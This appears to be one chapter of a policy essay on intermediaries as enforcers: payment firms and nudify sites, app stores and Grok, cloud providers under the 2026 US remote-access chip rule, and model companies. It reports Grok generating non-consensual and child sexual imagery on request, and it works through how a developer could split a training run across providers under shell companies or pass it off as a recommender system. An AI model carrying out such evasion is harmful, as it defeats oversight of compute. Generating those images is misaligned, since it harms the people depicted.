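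Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women. Half mentioned that the person pictured should have consented, but none checked. An image cost 31 cents on average on the cheapest paid plans. Five sites also sold access to their models through an API, which let others open nudify sites without building any AI.

Seventeen sites took cryptocurrency, and five of those took nothing else. Four offered a discount of 10 to 20 percent for paying that way. Sellers who offer such discounts presumably find cards expensive or unreliable, which suggests that card companies were already making business harder for some of these sites.

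*AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Lakatos and Mantzarlis, 2025) examined 85 sites for Indicator, a publication about digital deception. Wired reported its estimate that the sites might take in as much as $36 million a year. If customers paid all of it by card, at a 3 percent fee, the payment industry would earn about $1 million a year, so it has little to lose by refusing to serve these sites.

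The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) has the largest count, covering 181 sites. A web analytics company estimated that together they had about 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026.

| Study | Sites | Hosting, delivery and sign-in | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson and colleagues, July 2024 | 20 | Not counted | Cryptocurrency accepted on 17, PayPal on 8, credit cards on 7 |
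| Lakatos and Mantzarlis, 2025 | 85 | Amazon or Cloudflare on 62; Google sign-in on 53 | Some card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, March 2026 | 181 | Cloudflare on 104; Vercel on 28 | Square named on 39, Stripe on 25, PayPal on 20, Visa on 19, Mastercard on 14 |

For its 2026 payment figures, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue recorded which companies' names, logos or code appeared on a site. A site can display a Visa logo without being able to accept Visa payments, so the figures don't show which companies processed payments. When the institute's researchers followed the checkout process on 28 of the busier sites, they found "pay by card" buttons that led to cryptocurrency intermediaries. The site then receives cryptocurrency, and the customer's bank may see only a payment to the intermediary.

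Another site, with more than a million visitors a month, accepts 12 cryptocurrencies and recruits "dealers", who take customers' money through their personal Venmo, Cash App or Revolut accounts and pass it on. It advertises earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month for dealers. At least four of the 28 sites take Telegram Stars, a currency inside the messaging app Telegram that users can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. Some operators have used transaction laundering, as the poker companies did. In 2024 The Guardian traced payments for the nudify site Clothoff to a London company that supposedly sold products for architects.

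There are fewer operators than sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found at least 12 groups of sites whose identical icons suggested a shared owner. One of the busiest sites has companies in both England and Belize and puts its terms of service under Estonian law. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) had already found the same three companies listed in varying combinations on Clothoff and its sister sites. A payment firm that drops one operator could therefore affect several sites at once, if it recognises that they belong to the same operator. But an operator who loses one site has others ready to take its customers.

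### Laws against the tools

Lawmakers have moved quickly since 2025, but they have mostly targeted the people who make and share the images, the companies that supply the tools, and the platforms that carry the images. Few of the new duties fall on payment firms.

The US Take It Down Act became law in May 2025. Since 19 May 2026, it has required platforms that carry users' posts to remove an intimate image, real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a request from the person in it. The law does not cover a site that makes an image and gives it privately to the customer.

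Britain has gone further. Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime there to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, made it a crime to supply nudification tools. The Online Safety Act also gives the communications regulator, Ofcom, "business disruption" powers against firms that serve an offending site. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue thinks these powers might be used against firms that help nudify operators collect money, but is unsure whether they extend to cryptocurrency companies.

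California has come closest to a rule for intermediaries. A state law, AB 621, in force since January 2026, presumes that a firm is in violation if it keeps serving a deepfake pornography site for more than 30 days after receiving evidence about it. This works somewhat like the list of illegal gambling sites that American banks requested and never got. Someone else has to bring the firm the evidence, so it doesn't have to search for offenders or recognise them by a code.

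It is less clear who will report these sites. The women in nudified pictures have a much stronger grievance than the brand owners who report counterfeits, but they usually can't name the site responsible. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, says in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) that it is "almost impossible to determine what website generated the images". That leaves journalists, researchers and prosecutors to report the sites. Researchers in Gibson's group and at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue stopped short of using the tools. A payment company could avoid part of this problem by attempting test purchases that are then declined, as is done with counterfeiters. It wouldn't have to pay the operator or upload anyone's photograph.

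### The attorneys general's letters

In August 2025, 47 state and territory attorneys general wrote to payment companies and search engines about deepfake pornography. In the payment letter, dated 22 August, they asked Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple to describe how they found and cut off sellers of the images and the tools used to make them, and to commit to doing more (State Attorneys General, 2025). They wanted the companies to look for such sellers instead of waiting for complaints.

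They opened by stating their "utmost respect for the First Amendment". They cited the companies' own terms of service and card companies' earlier withdrawals from harmful businesses, but no statute that required any of this. By contrast, Spitzer's similar pressure on Citibank in 2002 ended in a signed settlement.

The signatories described the letter very differently to the public. *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, presented the letter as an attempt to open lines of communication. In *Attorney General Alan Wilson demands payment platforms stop enabling predators* (2025), from the South Carolina Attorney General's Office, Wilson warned the companies of "potential legal consequences" and promised that if they did not act voluntarily, "we'll force their hand".

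A Mastercard spokesperson told Payments Dive that the company had "zero tolerance for unlawful activity" and investigated specific cases when it learned of them. Mastercard was already doing this, and it is close to the opposite of what the attorneys general wanted, because the company still waits for complaints before it acts. The other five companies did not immediately respond.

The letter to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo was more specific. The attorneys general asked them to limit or redirect results for searches such as "undress apps", as they already did for searches about self-harm or bomb-making, PhillyVoice reported. Outsiders can check whether the companies do this. In research from December 2025 to March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found links to nudify tools on the first page of results at Google, Bing and Yahoo. Six AI chatbots, including Google's and Microsoft's,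 refused to list the tools when asked. Google and Microsoft could therefore recognise such requests, but their search engines still returned links to the tools.

Better search filters would still miss most of the traffic. About 25 percent of visits to the ten busiest sites came from unpaid search results, and 52 percent came from people who went straight to the address. As with offshore casinos, regular customers already know where to go. Display advertising supplied less than 3 percent of visits, although Indicator counted more than 25,000 nudify ads on Meta's platforms in 2025. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* reports at least 4,431 more after 4 December.

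### What happened when suppliers withdrew

The clearest success was the closure of MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sharing and commissioning deepfake pornography, in May 2025. The site said that an essential service provider, whose name is not public, had permanently cut it off and that it had lost data. The site's value lay in its years of accumulated videos and its community of buyers and sellers, which nobody could rebuild quickly.

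Sites that make images have much less to lose. Seven months later, Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* credited the closure with slowing the spread of deepfake nudes but found it "as easy as ever" to generate them. Ten leading nudify sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier. Clothoff's main address alone had 1.98 million, over twice its monthly average for the previous winter and spring. These totals can't show what traffic would have been without any pressure, and October was only two months after the attorneys general wrote. But traffic to the busiest sites showed no sign of a large effect on payments, which should have been visible by then.

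App stores offer a better test because researchers have searched them repeatedly. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women. Apple removed 27 of them and Google 31, but Google later reinstated many, according to a letter to attorneys general from the campaign group UltraViolet (2026). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found nudify apps easily in both stores in March, but the same search terms returned none in June.

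Two companies with complete control over their own app stores therefore took about five months, and several rounds of public complaint, to remove the obvious cases. The result also depends on search terms, because an app sold as a face-swapper or clothes-changer can do the same thing without the word "nudify" in its description. Many people use such apps innocently, and the 102 listings' combined 705 million downloads must include many of them.

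San Francisco sued the operators of 16 of these sites in August 2024 and later added others. Mantzarlis reported that by February 2026, 11 sites had shut down, at least in California, and two defendants had settled. The city expected to win by default against three more, including Itai Tech, which Bellingcat had linked to Clothoff. A default judgment against a company that never came to court may be hard to collect.

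In September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, used a court order to seize the web addresses of 12 sites that sold deepfake pornography of about 1,200 people (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). The case began when one woman complained that she had found herself on one of the sites. Bragg had charged nobody and acknowledged that many similar sites were still running (Lane, *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, 2026). He was most interested in what he called "the infrastructure of crime", and thought the companies hosting the content were a good place to start.

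The hosting figures partly support him. Cloudflare and Vercel serve about three-quarters of the 181 sites, a concentration that offshore casinos never had among their banks. However, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue warns that the sites use standard software that an operator can quickly move to another provider, so one company acting alone would achieve little. A nudify site that loses its host has many others to choose from, whereas a poker company that lost SunFirst had to find another failing bank.

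### Grok and the app stores

In the last days of 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, began asking its chatbot Grok in large numbers to undress women in photographs, and Grok did so in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 Grok images from 29 December to 8 January and found 101 sexualised images of children. It estimated a total of 23,000 over the 11 days, or one every 41 seconds, according to The Verge's *Payment processors were against CSAM until Grok started making it*. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

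On 9 January, X limited the feature to paying users. Henry Ajder, a researcher on deepfakes, told Fortune (2026) that the limit was "a blunt instrument" and that the price of a month's subscription would not stop people. The limit also put payment companies in an awkward position, because they had now processed a subscription for everyone who used the feature. The Verge contrasted their response with how aggressively card companies had policed such material in the past.

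A card network had no precise way to intervene. Subscribers paid X for an account with many uses, and neither the merchant category code nor the amount could show which of them wanted to undress someone in an image. The network could only threaten to cut off X altogether, which would have affected every subscriber.

Apple could intervene more precisely, because it reviews each new version of an app before customers can download it. Three senators publicly urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores, according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, published by Senator Ron Wyden's office. The apps stayed, but Apple had privately been pressing the developers for changes, according to a letter it sent the senators. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes the letter, which NBC News obtained. Apple decided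 that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but rejected the Grok app's update and warned that it might remove the app. It approved a later version after further changes, according to Mediaite's *Apple Threatened to Drop Elon Musk’s Grok From App Store*.

Apple could act as what Kraakman calls a chaperone, while a card network could only be a bouncer. Apple also had leverage that no supplier has over Clothoff, because carrying out its threat would have cut X off from every new iPhone user. It is hard to judge how much the threat contributed, since regulators in several countries were demanding safeguards when X added them on 14 January. Most of the improvement that followed came from the company that controlled the model. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that posts asking Grok to alter pictures of women fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, and Grok appeared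 to have stopped complying.

### Civitai, Steam and itch.io

Civitai is a website where people share AI image models, including small add-on files, made from a handful of photographs, that let a model reproduce a particular person's face or body. Its card processor dropped it in May 2025. The attorneys general cited this in a footnote as an example of the action they welcomed.

Civitai gave a different account, telling users that the processor would not support a site that allowed AI-generated adult content, even when that content was legal and moderated. If so, the processor was avoiding AI-generated adult content in general, not only images of real people. Both accounts may be accurate, because Civitai hosted a lot of lawful erotic art as well as AI models of actresses and influencers, and the processor did not need to distinguish between them.

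Civitai responded to the pressure the same week by banning models and images depicting real people, citing new laws as well. Users had saved many of the models, and by July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them re-uploaded to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models. Researchers had identified nearly 35,000 downloadable models of real people since late 2022, so the re-uploads preserved a substantial part of the collection. These counts don't show how many people kept using the models, but the files are easy to copy, and a ban on one site doesn't remove copies stored elsewhere.

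Two months later, a similar sequence of events affected video games that did not depict real people. In July 2025, Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women, asked payment companies to stop serving the game stores Steam and itch.io, which sold games with themes of rape and incest. Steam removed many titles and adopted a rule against content that might breach the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. The smaller store, itch.io, feared losing the ability to pay its developers, so it hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them. Some of the hidden games were not sexually explicit.

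The companies disagreed about who was responsible:

- **Collective Shout** said it had objected to games about sexual violence and not to adult games in general.
- **Mastercard** said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases.
- **Valve**, which owns Steam, said Mastercard would not talk to it directly. The processors had rejected Valve's policy of selling whatever was legal, and had cited a Mastercard rule against illegal or "brand-damaging" transactions.
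- **Itch.io** said it had had to act quickly to protect its payment arrangements. It later restored free adult games while it looked for processors willing to handle paid ones.

These statements conflict less than they first appear to, because Mastercard wrote a vague rule and left acquirers to interpret it, and the acquirers and processors, who would face the penalties, interpreted it broadly. Lawful games could therefore be removed without any company in the chain deciding that they should be. PC Gamer's *Remember when Mastercard pressured Steam to remove a bunch of NSFW games* also distinguishes Mastercard's own conduct from that of the processors that cited its policies.

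Licensed casinos had the same problem, but they could at least show a bank a licence. Sellers of erotic games and image-editing apps have no official document certifying that their products are acceptable. Lawful sellers of adult material and image software also vastly outnumber nudify sites, so even a fairly accurate filter would mostly flag lawful merchants, as in the base-rate example for gambling.

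### Limits on official pressure

American courts restrict how officials may pressure payment firms to drop a customer. In 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop serving Backpage, a classified-advertising site whose adult section he blamed for sex trafficking. Both companies withdrew within days. Backpage sued, and in *Backpage v. Dart* a federal appeals court ordered the sheriff to stop. It found that he had threatened the companies in order to shut down a publisher he could not close by lawful means, and that many of the ads were, or might be, lawful speech.

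The Supreme Court unanimously reinforced this in *NRA v. Vullo* in 2024. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to go easy on insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with the NRA. The court held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to avoid it, but they may not threaten enforcement to punish or suppress its speech.

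Spitzer faced no such obstacle with Citibank, because placing a bet is not speech, whereas making and selling images may be. That possibility probably explains the careful wording of the attorneys general's letter. It also makes South Carolina's press release unwise, because a company that lost its payment services could quote the promise to "force their hand" as evidence of a threat.

A nudify operator is unlikely to bring that case, because it would have to appear in an American court, reveal who owns it and argue for a right to sell tools whose main use is increasingly a crime. Civitai would have had a better claim if an official had forced its processor to drop it, since much of its material was lawful. The developers on Steam and itch.io could not use these precedents, because a private group applied the pressure and the First Amendment restrains only the government.

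On 7 August 2025, fifteen days before the attorneys general wrote to the payment companies, President Trump signed an order on "fair banking". It condemned financial firms that refuse customers because of their politics, their religion, or lawful business that the firm disfavours for political reasons. It also directed bank regulators to stop supervising banks on the basis of "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will make a bank look bad. In October, two of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed a rule that would bar their examiners from pushing banks to close accounts because of reputation risk.

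The Comptroller's office then reported on how large banks had treated lawful industries. According to PC Gamer, it listed adult entertainment among nine sectors with restricted access to banking. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote to Mastercard's chief executive that the network must not "countenance unlawful debanking by members that process transactions on its network". That could cover a processor that drops a game store and cites Mastercard's rules, but only if the refusal is already unlawful, and neither the order nor Ferguson's letter makes it unlawful.

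Courts are meanwhile making it riskier to keep doubtful customers. In July 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Visa must still face claims that it knew about and profited from child abuse videos on Pornhub, according to Law360's *Visa Can't Escape Claims It Helped Monetize Child Porn*. The ruling does not find Visa liable, but any payment firm would conclude from it that serving an adult site can lead to years of litigation.

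None of this protects a plainly illegal nudify site, and a bank can still refuse any merchant because of fraud or disputed charges. The conflict is over merchants between these cases, such as a general image editor that some customers misuse. A victim may sue a payment firm that keeps such a merchant, and in California a notice may start a 30-day clock. If the firm drops the merchant, a regulator may ask whether the business was lawful and why the firm objected to it.

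Congress spared banks this dilemma in gambling by shielding them from lawsuits for refusing payments by mistake. The Take It Down Act similarly protects platforms that remove an image in good faith, but not payment firms that refuse a merchant. Extending the protection to payment firms would make it safer for them to cut off nudify sites, but also stores like Steam or itch.io, unless it applied only to sellers that a court or regulator had already named.

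## Cloud providers as checkpoints for AI rules

A nudify site can run on ordinary rented servers and move to another host quickly. A company that trains one of the most capable AI models needs tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for months. Few firms own that many, so developers often rent them from cloud providers. A government that cannot reach a developer may therefore be able to reach its provider. In 2023 and 2024, researchers proposed making cloud providers check on AI developers in general, largely for safety. The United States has since adopted part of the idea, but only to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can rent in other countries.

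### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

In 2023, American cloud providers had no duty to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed adopting the know-your-customer check used in banking. A provider would identify any customer whose use of computing power passed a threshold, keep records, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The government could then order the provider to cut a customer off.

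The threshold was defined as a total number of computing operations. Cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour) and can convert chip-hours into operations.

Egan and Heim also argued that rented chips are easier to control than exported ones. Nobody can recall a chip after it has left the country, but a provider knows how much computing power each customer uses and can end a rental at any time. They therefore opposed a July 2023 bill to ban cloud access to restricted chips for users in China and Macau. They thought American cloud companies would lose business under a blanket ban while China built its own capacity or found access elsewhere.

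Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, extended the idea to four roles:

- **Securer:** the provider protects models and data from theft and attack.
- **Record keeper:** it keeps basic data on who used how much computing power.
- **Verifier:** it checks customers' identities and some of their claims, such as whether a training run was large enough that the developer had to report it.
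- **Enforcer:** it restricts or refuses computing power to customers who break the rules.

They compared this with airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to board some people. They also wanted the duties to cover AI companies that run their own data centres, because the most advanced research was happening at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them. In those cases, though, the provider would be checking on itself or on a partner whose success it profits from. SunFirst, the Utah bank that took an investment from a poker payment processor, is an example of such a conflict of interest ending badly.

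### What a provider can see

A cloud provider meters its own machines, so it knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long. It also has the customer's billing details and can observe how busy the chips are and how much data passes between them. In a training run, thousands of chips typically stay busy for weeks and constantly exchange results with one another. A finished model that answers questions from the public exchanges more data with outside users, and its workload rises and falls with demand.

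Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could probably use such information to distinguish training from other work and to measure its size without reading a customer's code or data. Finding out what data a developer used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, would require access to the code and data themselves. The researchers hoped that "confidential computing" would eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but the technology needed more development.

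Card issuers had to rely on merchant category codes that might be false, whereas a cloud provider measures its customers' usage itself, so customers can't falsify the measurements. But a customer can open an account through a shell company, and the usage data won't show who owns that company.

### How a large training run stands out

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is realistic for an H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. In an hour, one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations. The number of chip-hours needed is therefore:

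**10²⁶ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 69 million**

The developer needs about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days (2,160 hours), or about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million. A university laboratory that rents 64 chips for the same 90 days uses only about 138,000 chip-hours, so the provider cannot confuse the two customers.

Splitting the job across providers makes it less conspicuous:

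| Number of providers | Chips rented from each | Operations at each | Size compared with the laboratory's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10²⁶ | 500 times |
| 10 | 3,200 | 10²⁵ | 50 times |
| 100 | 320 | 10²⁴ | 5 times |

If a developer splits a run across ten providers, none of them sees a run that reaches the threshold. The providers could detect it by combining their records, and Egan and Heim recommended cooperation between providers for this reason. But if the developer rents from each provider under a different company name, adding up the records by customer won't reveal the run. The main drawback for the developer is that the run is slower, since the chips have to exchange results over connections between sites, which are much slower than those inside a data centre.

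### From identifying customers to licensing chips

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, advised that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore still rent advanced chips after the United States restricted sales of them to China in October 2022.

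Biden's executive order tried to make such rentals visible by directing the Commerce Department to have cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have applied to American providers and their foreign resellers. Heim and colleagues saw this as the start of a wider scheme, which they hoped would later include American customers.

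The department had not issued a final rule by 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its instruction to collect reports on training runs. The identity checks were also based on a 2021 order against foreign hackers, which Trump had signed in his first term and left in place. But the government turned to export licences to control Chinese companies' access.

The Biden administration had already moved in that direction in its last days. In the *AI Diffusion Rule*, published in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned cloud providers that they might be aiding and abetting an export violation if they helped train certain models for companies from most foreign countries. Prosecutors had used the same theory against broadcasters that carried casino ads. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

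That announcement caused confusion about what remained illegal. Quartz (2026) reported that the dispute was over whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said exporters still needed a licence to supply a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was located. The requirement dated from 2023.

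The know-your-customer idea survived as a condition of some export licences. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allowed exporters to apply to sell certain chips to China if the buyer screened remote users. The application also had to list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Around the same time, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on cloud access, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

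### The rule of 19 November 2026

The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its official text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

A "covered company" here is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

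| Who | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips | A licence, if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to a covered company |
| A data centre that starts serving a covered company later | A licence for the change of use |
| A data centre that was already serving one | A licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or it will "face future export restrictions" |
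| Anyone exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A licence whoever the data centre's customers are, unless the recipient has a US parent and the exporter files reports |

Data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for indirect Chinese ownership or control. Under export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and regulators can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. A data centre that never asks who owns its largest customer therefore has a weak defence if it claims ignorance. BIS will consider licence applications case by case.

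"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or a smaller number of newer, faster chips.

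Egan and Heim's threshold counted total operations, whereas the rule limits how much computing power a customer can use at once. The limit is low enough to make splitting a job difficult. In the example above, a developer using ten data centres would still have 3,200 chips in each, more than four times the limit. Staying under it would take at least 43 data centres, and even that might not work, because the rule adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a unit. A developer within the limit at a single site would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

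The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. The rest of the rule depends on quantity and ownership, which a provider can measure or investigate, but this exemption depends on what a job is for. A Chinese social network could claim to be training a recommender system while it trained a language model, much as poker companies passed off deposits as purchases of golf clubs. A provider might not be able to tell the difference without access to the customer's code.

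The rule requires a licence for the chips, although some news reports described it as treating remote access itself as an export. Wiley notes that it narrows the 2009 position without entirely reversing it. The rule appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because nobody exports or transfers anything abroad. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the American provider to identify that customer.

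The penalties are heavier than those in the 2006 Act. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the export regulations, set a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each wilful violation. BIS can also put foreign companies on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, or temporarily bar exports to them. It has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

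A data centre in Malaysia needs a continuing supply of advanced chips, most of which use American technology. It therefore has to take a threat to cut off that supply seriously, even if no American court can reach its owners. American gambling regulators had no comparable hold over a casino's bank in Antigua. The threat of losing supply would be weaker against a company that already had all the chips it wanted because, like a failing bank, it would have less to lose.

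### Nvidia as a second enforcer

Nvidia has begun to supervise its customers, much as card networks supervise acquirers. In early November 2026, it reportedly told foreign cloud companies to get at least 51 percent of their revenue from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia then warned customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

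On 30 November Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, which it hopes will help detect smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Software that monitors chips is better suited to detecting missing ones than to establishing who owns the company renting them.

The revenue quota is a crude test because it doesn't measure how many chips each customer uses. A cloud company that earns 60 percent of its revenue from China would fail even if every Chinese customer used fewer than 760 chips, while a company that earns 40 percent from a single Chinese developer renting thousands of chips could pass. Nvidia's quota therefore risks the same kind of overblocking that occurs when a card issuer refuses every payment coded 7995.

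### Overseas data centres and the first effects

The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, as summarised in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule targets this kind of arrangement. When an operator sits between the data centre and the user, the building's owner may not know who the user is. The rule covers "indirect" access for this reason, but enforcing it still requires someone to trace the chain of companies.

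Such arrangements show that Chinese developers wanted more computing power than they could get at home. They do not prove that anyone broke the law, because BIS had said for years that remote computing was outside its rules. Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable".

Early market data suggest that the new restrictions are having an effect. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. The rental price of a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 later in November, and Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones. At $7.19 an hour, $12.58 billion would rent about 200,000 of these chips for a year.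 Some of that business may only be delayed while data centres apply for licences.

Chinese developers expect delays. People familiar with Moonshot AI, which usually releases a major model every six months, told The Business Times that the interval could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing power. Its rival Z.AI had hoped to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, by the end of 2026. One source said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

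These are forecasts from anonymous sources, and Moonshot's assumes a complete loss of access, which the rule does not impose. Z.AI's model was already late, partly because American companies had made it harder to train on their models' answers. The company is also adapting. In November it released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let the model match others about three or four times as large.

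Chinese companies could also switch to smuggled chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each chip accounts for 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that is 750,000 to 1 million chips. The estimate is uncertain, but smuggling already appears to be a large alternative to renting.

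The black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million by 9 November, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). The rule took effect ten days later, so it can't have caused the rise directly, though buyers may have anticipated it or reacted to Nvidia's quota. A high price raises costs for developers who buy smuggled chips, but it also rewards smugglers for finding more.

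### Confidentiality, cost and customers who leave

Customers may not want a cloud provider to watch their work, especially when the provider competes with them. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent computing power to other AI developers and develop their own models. A sudden increase in a rival's chip use could reveal that it is training a new model.

Egan and Heim replied that providers already have this information, so setting a threshold on it doesn't reduce privacy. That is a good answer as long as the records stay with the provider, but it is less convincing when providers have to combine their records to find a job that a developer has split between them, since competitors would then learn about one another's customers. Egan and Heim asked the government for guidance on how providers could share information without breaking antitrust law.

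The cost of the checks themselves is a smaller problem. Heim and colleagues wanted to cover only customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. The November rule reaches smaller customers, but renting 760 chips at $2 an hour each still costs about $13 million a year. That is enough to justify carefully investigating who owns the customer, whereas banks had to make decisions about gambling payments of $100.

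The same sums give a provider more reason to ignore violations. American banks lost little by refusing gambling payments, but a data centre that refuses a large Chinese developer may lose much of its revenue. Outside checks are therefore more important than they were in gambling. Private checks by Nvidia have limits because Nvidia also profits when data centres buy more chips.

The exemption for American companies could strain relations with other countries. An American cloud company can receive chips in Malaysia without the new country licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The United States lost its trade dispute with Antigua over similar unequal treatment. It would have a stronger defence here because trade agreements make exceptions for national security. Even so, governments whose cooperation it needs may resent the exemption.

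Heim and colleagues considered international cooperation essential because developers could otherwise move to countries with weaker oversight. The November rule partly solves this by applying to the chips, whatever country the cloud provider is in. A Chinese company that leaves an American provider for a Malaysian or Brazilian one faces the same limit if both use Nvidia chips.

A Chinese developer can still use Chinese-made or smuggled chips, and SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to do more of their training inside China. Egan and Heim's objection to a blanket ban applies to that outcome. When a Chinese developer rents chips in Johor, the data centre can measure its use and end the contract. If the developer moves the same work to smuggled chips in China, it may pay more and finish later, but no cloud provider outside the country can see or stop the work.

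## AI companies that control access to their models

A Chinese developer that can't rent enough chips can still pay to use an American company's model and train its own model on the answers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their most capable models on computers they own or rent, and sell access through chat apps and APIs. Every request passes through their systems, so the companies can refuse it, limit the customer's usage or close the account.

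An AI company that controls access to its models is an intermediary only for rules that bind somebody else. A law requiring developers to test their models binds the company itself. But someone who uses Claude to break into a hospital's network is violating a law against hacking, and an app maker who builds a nudify tool on another company's API may be violating a law against supplying such tools. In those cases the model company can help enforce the law by denying access to its model, much as a bank could help enforce American gambling law by blocking payments to a casino in Antigua.

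A card issuer had to judge a bet by a four-digit code, whereas a model company receives the full text of each request and produces the answer. Even so, the text may not reveal whether the request is allowed. Looking for weak points in a network is a normal commercial service if the owner has agreed to it and usually a crime if not. Attempts to copy a model can also look innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of an ordinary request for data analysis, which becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts.

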